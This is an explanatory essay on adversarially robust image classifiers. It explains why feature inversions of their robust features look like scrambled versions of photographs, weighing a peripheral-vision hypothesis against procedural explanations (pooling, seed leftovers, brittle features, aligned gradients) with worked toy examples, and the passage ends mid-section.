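# Why images of adversarially robust features look scrambled

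## The images, the question and the terms needed

An image classifier is a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numerical weights, that takes in a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "frog". With most classifiers, someone who has access to the network can alter a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the network returns a wrong label, often with high confidence. An adversarially robust network withstands such alterations up to a certain size. Its robust features are, roughly, the properties of a picture that still indicate the right label after the alteration.

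Researchers can turn a network's features back into a picture through a procedure called feature inversion. They start with a photograph and a second image, the seed, which may be random noise. They then adjust the seed's pixels until the network responds to both images in the same way. If the network is robust, the result is called a robust image. A robust image made from a photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but the local detail is jumbled, with texture-like distortions where the photograph has clean edges and parts. In MIT News' *The benefits of peripheral vision for machines* (March 2022), the vision scientist Thomas Wallis described such images as scrambled versions of the real ones.

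Feature inversion on an ordinarily trained network produces a standard image. If the seed is noise, the standard image still looks like noise. Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, say that their standard images do not resemble the targets. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that if the seed is an unrelated photograph, the standard image tends to look like that photograph. Yet the ordinary network responds to the standard image almost exactly as it does to the target.

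Recognisable inversions also occur in networks newer than those of 2019. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports them for robust versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Different noise seeds gave different pictures of the same content, some mirrored left to right.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a deep network misclassify it. They searched for the change that most increased the network's error, and the same change often fooled a second network trained on different images. An input changed in this way is called an adversarial example. In an example from MIT News, a person still sees a car in the altered image, but a network confidently labels it a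 cake.

The word "slightly" needs a number, and that number is the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$: the largest change an attacker may make. If $\delta$ is the list of changes to the individual pixel values, there are two common ways to measure its size:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value. The L2 size combines the changes across the whole picture, so an attacker can make a small change everywhere or a large change in one spot. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses a robust ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, with an L2 budget of 3. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 values. If they run from 0 to 1, a budget of 3 allows an attacker to shift every value by just under two of the usual 255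 brightness steps, or to turn three black pixels fully white. An L-infinity budget of two brightness steps would allow only the first of these changes.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used a simple weighted sum to explain why two brightness steps can matter. Suppose a unit in the network adds up all 150,000 values, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.01. An attacker who shifts every value by two steps, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, moves the sum by about 12. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically move it by about 0.03. For a fixed limit on each pixel, the attacker's total effect grows with the number of pixels. In the paper's best-known demonstration, the change that fooled GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, was only as large as the smallest step in an 8-bit image file.

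Attackers mostly use projected gradient descent to find a change to a picture that makes a real network fail. The attacker computes the gradient of the network's loss (its measure of error) with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which small changes raise the loss fastest, and takes a small step in that direction. If the step leads outside the budget, the attacker moves to the nearest picture inside it, which is the "projection", and then repeats the cycle. (The word "descent" comes from the same algorithm with the sign reversed, which lowers the loss.) The search isn't guaranteed to find the worst change, so a network that withstands it may still fail against a better attack.

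Adversarial training builds this attack into learning. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small on pictures $x$ with labels $y$. In the form that Engstrom and colleagues use, adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Bigr]$$

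Here $L$ is the loss, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all labelled pictures, and the condition under the maximum keeps each change within the budget. The attacker chooses changes that maximize the loss, and the trainer chooses weights that minimize the average of those maximum losses. Attacks computed for earlier weights become outdated as the weights change, so the trainer has to compute new ones at every step.

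Training on pictures with random noise added protects a network from attack much less than adversarial training does. Goodfellow and colleagues tested networks on handwritten digits altered by their own one-step attack. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the digits, one trained with random changes of the maximum permitted size to each pixel misclassified 86.2%, and an adversarially trained one misclassified 17.9%. Adversarial training worked better because it used the worst changes, which random noise almost never produces.

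### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the attacker exploits patterns that predict the label in both the training and test sets but that a small change can reverse. They attribute adversarial examples to these patterns rather than to the arithmetic of large sums.

Their definitions use a task with two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$; say dog and frog. A feature $f$ is any function that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label:

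$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,y\, f(x)\,\bigr]\;\ge\;\rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, or simply a robust feature, if some correlation remains after an attacker has done the worst the budget allows to every picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Bigr]\;\ge\;\gamma$$

The symbol $\inf$ stands for the lowest value the attacker can force. Furriness is an example of a robust feature. Dogs score high on it and frogs low, and shifting the pixels in a photograph of a dog by two brightness steps can't make the dog look hairless. If most of the dog photographs came from one make of camera that leaves a faint grain in the image, that grain would be a useful feature but not a robust one. It would predict "dog" well, but an attacker could erase it, or add it to a photograph of a frog, without anyone noticing.

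Suppose both features start with a correlation of 0.6 (the numbers here are invented). If the attacker can lower the furriness score by at most 0.1, its correlation stays at 0.5 or above. If the attacker can lower the grain score by 1.5, its correlation falls to −0.9, and the grain now strongly predicts the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label on unaltered pictures, so it doesn't favour furriness over grain, whereas adversarial training penalises reliance on the grain.

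It is still unclear how much of the problem this account explains. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples may have other causes, and they cite attacks that exploit no useful feature. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) traces the vulnerability to the very wide range of images that a network accepts as instances of a concept. Samples that CLIP accepted as "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise to a person, much as standard images do.

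A deep network processes a picture in layers. The last layer does little more than compute a weighted sum of its inputs for each label. Those inputs come from the penultimate layer, and Ilyas and colleagues treat them as the features the classifier uses. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 of these features, while the picture has about 150,000 values. The robust and standard images described above were made by matching these features, which leaves much of the picture undetermined.

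### Fovea, periphery and metamers

Human vision loses information too, and unevenly. The fovea is a small pit in the retina that serves the centre of gaze. According to *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*, it takes up 1% or less of the retina's surface but accounts for half of the visual cortex. Vision scientists often use "peripheral vision" loosely to mean everything a person sees outside the small central area that the fovea covers.

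Eccentricity is the distance of an object from the centre of gaze, in degrees of visual angle. A thumb at arm's length covers very roughly two degrees. The sharpness of vision falls quickly with eccentricity. In *Crowding changes appearance systematically in peripheral, amblyopic, and developing vision*, ten adults had to locate a gap in a small figure. They needed a gap of 2.3 minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree) at 2.5 degrees and 11.4 at 15 degrees, almost five times as wide.

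Metamers are physically different images that a given observer cannot tell apart. The classic cases come from colour vision. Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026), in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, trace the idea to Newton, who noted that a mixture of wavelengths can match the colour of a single one. The eye has only three classes of cone, so two lights look identical if each class responds equally to both. Broderick and colleagues extend the term to models, calling two different images model metamers if the model represents them identically.

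A robust image is therefore as close as the optimisation can get to a metamer of its photograph for the robust network. A standard image is a metamer of its photograph for the ordinary network. These images need not be metamers for people. People looking straight at a robust image can easily tell it from the photograph, but they might not be able to when it is at the corner of the eye. Harrington and Deza went on to test this.

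### Wallis's question

Wallis, a professor of perception at the Technical University of Darmstadt, took no part in Harrington and Deza's work. He had studied how well people can spot distortions in the periphery in *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* (Wallis, Funke and colleagues, 2019). Commenting on the new results for MIT News, he asked why robust images look the way they do. As he read them, Harrington and Deza suggest that one mechanism, "learning to ignore some visual input changes in the periphery", could explain both why the images look as they do and why training on them makes a network harder to attack. He called the hypothesis intriguing and worth further investigation.

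Wallis's sentence is about ignoring some *changes* in peripheral input, which is different from ignoring the input. *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision* (Strasburger, 2020) includes a picture of a duck roughly four degrees from the point where the reader should look. The duck's orientation is easy to make out when it is alone, but not when other ducks surround it, even at the same size and distance. If someone turned the middle duck round, the reader would probably miss the change but still see that there are birds on the page. The reader's visual system uses the peripheral input but misses one kind of change to it. Wallis's sentence therefore does not predict that a network would disregard the margins of every photograph.

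A standard image classifier has no centre of gaze and no periphery, and it processes the whole picture at the same resolution. So "in the periphery" can describe only human vision. The network could still discard the same *kind* of detail as a person does, but it would have to do so wherever that detail occurs in the picture. The testable form of the peripheral hypothesis is that robust images look scrambled, and confer robustness, because robust networks discard the kind of detail that human peripheral vision discards.

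That sentence makes two claims. The appearance claim is that this shared loss of detail explains why robust images look as they do. The robustness claim is that losing such detail makes a network hard to fool. Harrington and Deza focus more on the robustness claim and ask whether adversarially trained networks are robust *because* they encode objects somewhat as human peripheral vision does, while Wallis begins with how the images look.

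The appearance claim and the robustness claim could each be true without the other. Robust images might closely resemble peripheral vision even if the resemblance does nothing to stop an attack. Peripheral-style processing might also protect a network even if robust images look scrambled for another reason. Comparing images, by eye or by measurement, provides evidence about the appearance claim, but testing the robustness claim requires training networks and then attacking them.

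The appearance claim has four main rivals, and none of them mentions the human eye:

- The scrambling may come from the image-making procedure, which matches a couple of thousand numbers and leaves everything else to the seed and the optimiser.
- Adversarial training may simply strip out brittle features like the camera grain, so that a robust image shows whatever useful features are left.
- The gradients of robust networks may line up with the structure of natural images, as *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* takes them to do, so that each step of feature inversion draws something a person can recognise.
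- Robust networks may rely on coarse detail and respond weakly to fine detail, in which case an inversion would pin down the broad layout and leave the rest loose.

These explanations can overlap. The image-making procedure could cause the jumble, while the loss of brittle features explains why it contains a recognisable dog. Reliance on coarse detail is the hardest explanation to separate from the peripheral hypothesis, because peripheral vision also loses fine detail first. In a careless comparison, a network that only blurred its input would seem to match peripheral vision.

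## How the images are made and what the procedure contributes to their look

The usual recipe for robust images comes from Ilyas and colleagues. They wanted a training set holding only the features that a robust network uses, so they had to remake every photograph in the original set. For a photograph $x$ with label $y$, the recipe runs as follows:

1. Train a network adversarially and remove its last layer. What is left is a function $g$ that turns a picture into its penultimate-layer features.
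2. Pick a seed $x_0$, usually another training photograph drawn at random. Call the working picture $z$ and start it at $z = x_0$.
3. Measure the distance between the network's responses to the working picture and to the target, $\|g(z)-g(x)\|_2$.
4. Compute the gradient of that distance with respect to the pixels of $z$, and move $z$ a fixed L2 length in the opposite direction.
5. Clip $z$: if a pixel value has left the range from 0 to 1, set it back to the nearer end.
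6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a set number of times, then store the final $z$ with the label $y$.

If step 1 uses an ordinarily trained network, the same loop produces a standard image. The photograph $x$ affects the loop only through $g(x)$, so the loop never compares the pixels of $z$ with those of $x$.

On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, Ilyas and colleagues took 1,000 steps of length 0.1 when the seed was a photograph, and 10,000 steps when it was noise. On Restricted ImageNet, a part of the large ImageNet photograph collection sorted into nine kinds of animal, they took 2,000 steps of length 1. Spread evenly over the 150,000 values of a picture, a step of length 1 changes each value by about two thirds of a brightness level, which is too little to see. But 2,000 such steps could cover about five times the L2 distance between an all-black picture and an all-white one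 of that size, which is about 388.

Engstrom and colleagues took 10,000 steps of length 1. They limited the total change to 1,000, which is no limit in practice because no two valid pictures are that far apart. They used no image prior, a component that steers the result towards natural-looking pictures. Many earlier inversion methods had used one, and others had trained a second network to do the inverting. Engstrom and colleagues objected that with a prior it is hard to tell which parts of the result come from the network. Without one, the scrambling can't have been caused by a smoothing term, and the dog can only have come from the network and the seed.

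Harrington and Deza used the released code and ResNet-50s. They picked 100 target photographs from each of the nine animal classes, later dropped five greyscale ones, and made a robust and a standard image of each target from two different noise seeds. They used the same number of steps for both networks.

### What the seed leaves behind

A row of four pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 10, shows what the loop takes from the target and the seed. The target is (9, 7, 1, 3), bright on the left and dark on the right. The seed is (4, 6, 5, 5), a nearly even grey.

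Suppose the network measures only the average of the left pair of pixels and the average of the right pair. These averages are 8 and 2 for the target and 5 and 5 for the seed. Both pixels in a pair count equally towards its average, so the gradient moves them together, and a step of length 1 adds 0.5 to each left pixel and subtracts 0.5 from each right one. After six steps the working picture is (7, 9, 2, 2), and both averages match the target's. The picture now has the target's layout, bright then dark, but its fine detail comes from the seed. In the left pair, the second pixel is brighter than the first by 2, as in the seed, whereas in the target it is darker by 2.

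Now suppose the network measures only an alternating pattern, $(x_1-x_2+x_3-x_4)/2$. The target gives 0 and the seed gives −1. A single step of length 1 raises the seed's value to 0 and produces (4.5, 5.5, 5.5, 4.5). The network responds identically to this picture and the target, but a person would still see the grey seed.

In both cases the loop stopped at the picture nearest to the seed that has the target's measurements. The same holds for any network that computes only weighted sums, $g(x)=Wx$, if clipping never comes into play:

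$$z_{\text{final}} = P\,x + (I-P)\,x_0$$

Here $P$ keeps only the part of a picture that the weights $W$ can detect, and $I$ leaves a picture unchanged. The resulting image combines the part of the target that the network can detect with the part of the seed that it can't. Running the loop longer would not remove what is left of the seed, because the gradient only changes the part of the image that the network can detect.

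How much of the target shows depends on how much of the difference between target and seed lies in the measured directions. The number of measurements is a poor guide to this. A linear network with 2,048 features could fix at most 2,048 of the 150,000 independent directions in a Restricted ImageNet picture, under 1.4%, but the seed need not dominate, because those directions can contain much of the difference. In the four-pixel case, the squared distance between target and seed is 46. Matching the two averages removes 36 of that, and matching the alternating pattern removes 1.

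Deep networks are not linear, and the directions they measure shift as the working picture changes, so the formula holds only loosely for them. Ilyas and colleagues still assume something similar, that the loop does not change any feature it does not optimise, so they draw the seed without regard to the label. A seed photograph may leave some grain or background in the new picture, but dog and frog pictures get their seeds from the same pool, so these leftovers can't help a network tell dogs from frogs. They chose photographs as seeds to suit the training set, not because of how the images would look.

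The four-pixel cases reproduce, in caricature, what happens with real networks. Standard images usually keep the look of their seeds, while robust images look like the target whichever seed Engstrom and colleagues start from. (For standard images the seed also affects what a second network can learn from them. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues found that a network trained on noise-seeded ones got only 46% of ordinary test pictures right, against 88% for photograph-seeded ones.)

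Engstrom and colleagues also measured how far the loop has to move the picture from the seed. They reran it while limiting the L2 distance between the working picture and the seed, and plotted how closely the network's response could approach its response to the target as they relaxed the limit. The standard network's response came close when the picture had hardly moved, but the robust network's stayed far off until the limit was much larger than the perturbation budget used in training. Even under a tight limit, when the match was poor, the robust network's picture already showed some salient features of the target. The four-pixel case has the same asymmetry, since the alternating pattern needed a total change of 1 and the two averages needed 6.

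Robust images are mostly target, but the seed may still leave a trace in them. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) give a clear example in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, though with a different procedure. Instead of matching a target photograph, they adjust a seed to raise a robust network's score for a chosen class. They used this to sharpen small pictures. They enlarged a picture seven or eight times by repeating its pixels, which gives a mosaic of flat squares, and then raised the score of the correct class while limiting how much the picture could change. The results were sharper where they showed the animal, but some of the mosaic was still visible. Santurkar and colleagues attributed this to the crude starting image and expected a smoother enlargement to give better results.

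To generate pictures from scratch, they fitted a bell-shaped (multivariate normal) distribution to the pixels of all the photographs in a class and drew seeds from it. Such a seed already has some of the typical colours and coarse layout of its class. They then took 60 steps of length 1 and allowed a total change of at most 40, about a tenth of the distance from black to white. Some of the global order in these pictures must therefore come from the seed. Harrington and Deza started from noise, so any global order in their images can't have come from the seed.

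### Averaging over positions

Traces of the seed left in a robust image could account for its grain and stray colour, but they don't account so well for jumbled parts, such as an ear too close to the neck. The jumbling may instead have to do with which layer the loop matches.

Near its output, a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 maps, one for each feature. Each map records how strongly the feature occurs at each position in a 7 by 7 grid. The network then replaces each map with the average of its 49 values, an operation called global average pooling. *Wise-SrNet* (2021) proposes an alternative to this operation and describes the loss of spatial information as the operation's main drawback. The 2,048 averages are the penultimate-layer features, and they are the loop's only target.

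Shrink the grid to four cells and the number of features to two, an ear detector and a paw detector. In the photograph the ear is at the top left and the paw at the bottom right:

$$\text{ear} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{paw} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each map averages 0.25, and still does if the ear and the paw trade places. The distance between the two responses is zero, so the loop doesn't swap them back. With one part to a cell, twelve arrangements give this response. Two half-strength ears in different cells also give it, so the loop might settle on faint duplicates. The arrangement it reaches depends on the seed. On this account, a robust image looks scrambled because the procedure matches only averages, which don't depend on where the parts are.

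Work on visual texture had already shown that matching averages can have this effect. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, started from noise and changed it until certain statistics of a network's responses matched those of a sample picture. The network was VGG-19, an ordinary object classifier. For each of several layers they computed how strongly every pair of features occurs together, summed over all positions:

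$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}\,F_{jk}$$

where $F_{ik}$ is the response of feature $i$ at position $k$. Because the sum runs over every position, $G$ holds no record of where anything was. For samples such as gravel or foliage, where position hardly matters, people could barely tell the new pictures from the originals. When the sample was a photograph of an object, the result kept the local structure and lost the overall arrangement. The intact regions grew as Gatys and colleagues included higher layers, whose units each respond to a larger part of the picture. They also tried matching only the average of each feature in five layers, 1,024 numbers in all, which is the closest thing in their paper to what the robust-image loop does. That was enough to produce what they called interesting textures.

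The statistics seem to produce much of this effect regardless of what the network has learned. Gatys and colleagues got nothing useful from a VGG network with random weights and concluded that training was crucial. But *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) later produced good textures from one layer of random filters, given enough of them. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) repeated the synthesis and again reported that it preserves texture but not spatial structure.

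A classifier can do well on such scrambled pictures. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, altered a ResNet-50 so that each unit in its last maps could respond only to a small square of the picture. The resulting network, BagNet, averages the evidence for each class across all the squares, so their order makes no difference. With squares of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the picture, the correct label was among BagNet's five best guesses 87.6% of the time. Brendel and Bethge also applied the texture synthesis of Gatys and colleagues to photographs and gave the results to VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled pictures much harder to recognise. If classifiers need so little information about arrangement, inverting one might well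 produce a picture with its parts in the wrong places.

### Where the averaging account falls short

Engstrom and colleagues compared a standard and a robust ResNet-50 that have the same architecture and average their last feature maps in the same way, but were trained differently. On Restricted ImageNet, the standard network classifies 98.0% of clean images correctly, but only 4.7% after an attack with an L2 budget of 3. The robust network classifies 92.4% of clean images correctly, and 81.9% after an attack with the same budget. Only the robust network gives recognisable inversions, and averaging cannot explain that difference because both networks do it.

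Averaging alone does not explain the jumble, because a standard image started from a photograph looks like an intact picture of something else, not a jumble of the target's parts. Averaging lets the loop rearrange those parts, but a viewer sees a rearranged dog only if the 2,048 features respond to ears and paws.

Another experiment by Engstrom and colleagues suggests that only the robust network's features correspond to things people can recognise. They raised one feature at a time as high as it would go, instead of matching a whole response. In the robust network, a given feature produced the same thing, such as stripes or red limbs, from every seed they used. In the standard network, this mostly produced abstract patterns or something close to the seed. VGG-16, which dates from before global averaging became common, did little better with ordinary training. The ear-and-paw grid is therefore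 a fair simplification of a robust ResNet-50. For a standard one, the cells would contain patterns that people can't see, so shuffling them would not look like scrambling. The scrambled look may require both robust training, which makes the parts visible, and averaging, which loosens their positions.

Even in a robust network, averaging discards less information about position than the grid example suggests. The units in the last maps of an ordinary ResNet-50 have receptive fields, the regions of the picture that can affect them, large enough to overlap almost completely, so a unit can respond to an arrangement of parts. If we add a third detector to the grid, for "ear above and to the left of a paw", it responds to the original photograph but not to the swapped one. Its average then differs between the two, and the loop will undo the swap. Brendel and Bethge found signs of this in real networks.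 They blanked out patches of a picture one by one and then all together, and checked whether the separate effects on the class score added up to the joint effect. For VGG-16 they nearly did once the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart, as they would for a BagNet. Deeper networks showed more interaction between distant parts. The procedural explanation therefore fits BagNet, where averaging does erase order, better than it fits the ResNet-50 used to make the robust images.

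Information about position also enters from the edges of the image. Before most of its operations, a convolutional network pads the border of each map with zeros, and units near the border can respond to them. Gatys and colleagues found signs of this by accident. One of their sample pictures had a yellow box drawn near its bottom left corner, and the box also appeared near that corner in the synthesised textures, although their statistics recorded no positions. They found that some features in the network's maps were active only along the edges, and suspected that the padding was the cause. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) tested whether information about position survives averaging. It trained networks to predict which cell of a grid an input occupied, using only the averaged features, and they succeeded. The information about position lay in which features were active. Shuffling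 the order of the features destroyed it but did much less harm to object recognition.

Engstrom and colleagues inverted structured random patterns, as well as objects from classes absent from their network's training data, and the results consistently resembled the targets. A pattern is recognizable mainly by its arrangement, so the loop could not have recovered it unless the averages carried some information about layout. That information helps to explain why robust images are not scrambled more thoroughly.

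The analogy with texture synthesis is also imperfect. Brendel and Bethge remark that practitioners know the method of Gatys and colleagues fails on ResNets, for reasons not fully understood. On VGG-19, the method starts from noise and produces convincing texture using an ordinarily trained network, which inverting a standard ResNet-50 does not. One likely reason is that Gatys and colleagues matched early layers as well as late ones. Early layers respond to edges and colours, so matching them forces the picture to have natural-looking local detail, whereas the robust-image loop has no such constraint. Texture synthesis therefore shows that matching statistics without positions can scramble a photograph, but it is weaker evidence that this is what scrambles the robust images.

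### How scrambled the images are

It is hard to say how scrambled the images look, because researchers describe them differently. Engstrom and colleagues describe their robust images as perceptually similar to the targets in their high-level features, though not an exact match. Santurkar and colleagues call their generated pictures diverse and realistic. Harrington and Deza, using the same family of networks, write of "localized texture-like distortions", and Wallis of scrambled versions of real images. The descriptions differ partly because the 2019 papers were written to show that robust networks give recognisable pictures when others give noise, so they emphasise the likeness, while a vision scientist comparing the picture with the photograph notices which parts have moved.

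The closest the two 2019 papers come to measuring the look of the images is a comparison by Santurkar and colleagues, who scored their generated ImageNet pictures against those of BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. Their pictures did better on the Inception Score (259 to 233), which is higher when another network labels the pictures confidently and they cover many classes. They did far worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance (36.0 to 7.4, where lower is better), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the good Inception Score to the pictures being essentially adversarial examples, which other networks also label with high confidence. The pictures contain strong evidence for their class but, taken together, differ noticeably from photographs. This is consistent with a jumble of convincing parts, but equally consistent with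 odd colours or leftover traces of the seed, since neither score specifically measures arrangement.

### Newer inversions

Some recent work changes parts of the procedure, which gives a rough idea of how much each part matters. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) studies making a network robust by training it to imitate another robust network. It inverts the penultimate layer from uniform noise, as before, but with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each pixel instead of taking steps of fixed total length. Inversions of photographs the network had been able to learn kept clear object shapes, and differed sharply from inversions of photographs it could not learn. Since the procedure was the same for both groups, the quality of an inversion must depend heavily on what the network has learned about the photograph.

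Robust versions of CLIP produce more faithful images than the 2019 robust networks. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* matches the angle between two response vectors and ignores their lengths. It reports inversions that approximate the original's subject, colours and structure well, including small details such as text. Text is a demanding test because shuffling a word's letters changes the word. Non-robust encoders gave nothing meaningful without an added image prior, so the gap between robust and ordinary training appears here too. But severe jumbling does not seem inevitable. Robust CLIP differs from the 2019 networks in its training data, its task and how the loop compares responses, so it is unclear which of these caused the improvement.

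*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) inverts transformers, networks that cut a picture into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. It compares the widely used DeiT-S with a design that selects patches in loose imitation of the eye's fovea, and finds clearer object structure in the foveated design's inversions. Both sets of inversions use a Deep Image Prior, in which the loop adjusts the weights of an untrained image-producing network instead of adjusting the pixels directly. That network has a built-in bias towards natural-looking pictures. The prior was the same for both transformers, so it can't explain the difference between them. But it may well explain why either inversion looks like a picture at all, so the result can't be compared with the prior-free inversions of Engstrom and colleagues.

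None of these studies changes only the averaging. A direct test would run the loop twice on one robust ResNet-50 from the same noise seed, once to match the 2,048 averages and once to match the full 7-by-7 maps before the network averages them. If the ears and paws returned to their normal places in the second run, averaging would be the main cause of the scrambling. If they stayed jumbled, the cause would be information that the robust features themselves discard. The test would need a control, though, because the full maps contain 49 times as many numbers, and matching that many would constrain the image more even if they didn't record position.

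## Why the images resemble the photographs at all

Standard and robust networks both average their maps, so adversarial training must be what makes the dog recognizable. The training may remove brittle features, turn the network's gradients towards natural images, make the network rely on coarse detail or clean up its internal features. If one of these changes also explained why the images look scrambled, the peripheral hypothesis would have little left to explain about their appearance.

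### Removing brittle features

Ilyas and colleagues worked out the effect of adversarial training mathematically for a very simple kind of data. Their "pictures" are short lists of measurements $x$. Dogs ($y=+1$) form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud around an average $\mu$, and frogs ($y=-1$) form a cloud of the same shape around $-\mu$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how far the clouds spread. A learner picks the $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ that make the training examples most probable, and then labels a new picture by the sign of a weighted sum:

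$$\hat y = \operatorname{sign}\bigl(x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu\bigr)$$

If the measurements vary independently, the weight on each one is its mean divided by its variance.

In an example with invented numbers, furriness has a mean of 1 and a variance of 4 for dogs, and camera grain has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01. Grain is the better clue because its mean is two standard deviations from zero, while the mean of furriness is only half a standard deviation from zero. The ordinary learner gives furriness a weight of 0.25 and grain a weight of 20. But grain is also easy to attack, because a shift of 0.4 turns the average dog's grain into the average frog's, whereas furriness would have to shift by 2.

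The robust learner minimises its loss after the worst shift within an L2 budget. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for small enough budgets, it learns the same means as before but a different covariance:

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\,\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda\, I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\,\Sigma + \tfrac14\,\Sigma^2}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, so the middle term adds the same amount to every variance, and $\lambda$ is a positive number that falls as the budget grows. As the budget shrinks to nothing, $\lambda$ grows without limit and the formula gives back $\Sigma$. Setting $\lambda=1$ for illustration, the two variances become:

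$$2+1+\sqrt{4+4}\approx 5.83 \qquad\qquad 0.005+1+\sqrt{0.01+0.000025}\approx 1.105$$

The weights are now $1/5.83\approx 0.17$ for furriness and $0.2/1.105\approx 0.18$ for grain. Furriness has lost about a third of its weight and grain has lost 99%, because the learner treats the grain as about 110 times more variable than it is. An attacker needs a shift of about 0.83 to flip the label of the average dog, up from 0.21. In return, accuracy on unaltered pictures falls from about 98% to 73%, since the learner has largely given up its best clue. (The theorem concerns a slightly relaxed problem that becomes exact as the number of measurements grows, so a case with two can only illustrate it.)

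The same weights can be used to work out what this account predicts about the images. Suppose the seed is the average frog and the target is the average dog, which differ by 2 in furriness, and the loop makes the smallest change that gives the seed the target's weighted sum. With the ordinary weights, the loop raises furriness by only 0.005 and makes up the rest of the sum by changing the grain, so the picture still looks like a frog. With the robust weights, it raises furriness by 1.15. A robust image resembles its target because the loop can no longer match the target's weighted sum through invisible changes.

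The best evidence that such shortcuts exist in real photographs comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They made small adversarial changes to each training photograph so that an ordinary network classified it as some other class, chosen at random, and then relabelled it as that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "frog". New networks trained on these pictures and tested on untouched photographs with the correct labels got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet, where guessing would give about 10% and 11%. They can only have learned to do this from the small changes.

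Those changes might have contained faint visible traces of a frog, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement by Gabriel Goh suggesting that such traces account for a small part of the accuracy. They address this with a second version of the training set, in which the new label depends on the old one by a fixed rule, so that every dog is relabeled as, for example, a frog. A network that learned from the visible content would call dogs frogs in the test. The networks trained on this version still got 43.7% and 64.4% right, so invisible features must have outweighed the visible ones much of the time.

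Brittle features are therefore real and useful, even if some attacks exploit no feature of the data. But their removal mainly explains what is missing from a robust image. A feature counts as robust if it stays useful under limited pixel changes, whether or not people can recognize it, so the features left over may not look like ears and paws. They also don't have to specify a position. "An ear at the top left" and "an ear somewhere" can both survive an attack, and an inversion would look very different depending on which the network had learned.

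### Gradients that point towards natural images

The two-measurement case also suggests why feature inversion produces recognisable images. The gradient of a weighted sum is its list of weights. For the ordinary learner, the gradient is about 78 degrees from the line between the average frog and the average dog, so following it hardly makes a frog more like a dog. For the robust learner, the angle is about 35 degrees. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version, in which the worst possible angle can be smaller for the robust classifier.

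Researchers call this effect in real networks perceptually aligned gradients. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) point out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that the name covers several observations. One is that a robust network's gradient at a photograph tends to highlight the object. Another, which is closer to feature inversion, is that repeatedly following the gradient of a class score tends to produce an image of a member of that class.

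Their explanation starts from the idea that natural images fill only a thin, curved sheet, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel settings. Changing a photograph along the manifold gives another natural-looking picture, while leaving it gives something like static. If $u$ is faint random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each pixel, the network's response $f$ changes by about $\nabla f\cdot u$, and the average squared change splits into two parts:

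$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\bigr] \approx \sigma^2\bigl(\|\nabla_{\text{on}}f\|^2 + \|\nabla_{\text{off}}f\|^2\bigr)$$

The subscripts mark the gradient's components along the manifold and perpendicular to it. If noise that leaves the manifold causes only 1% of the squared change, then only 1% of the gradient's squared length points off the manifold, and the gradient is within about 6 degrees of it. So a network that hardly reacts to off-manifold noise must have gradients that point towards other natural images.

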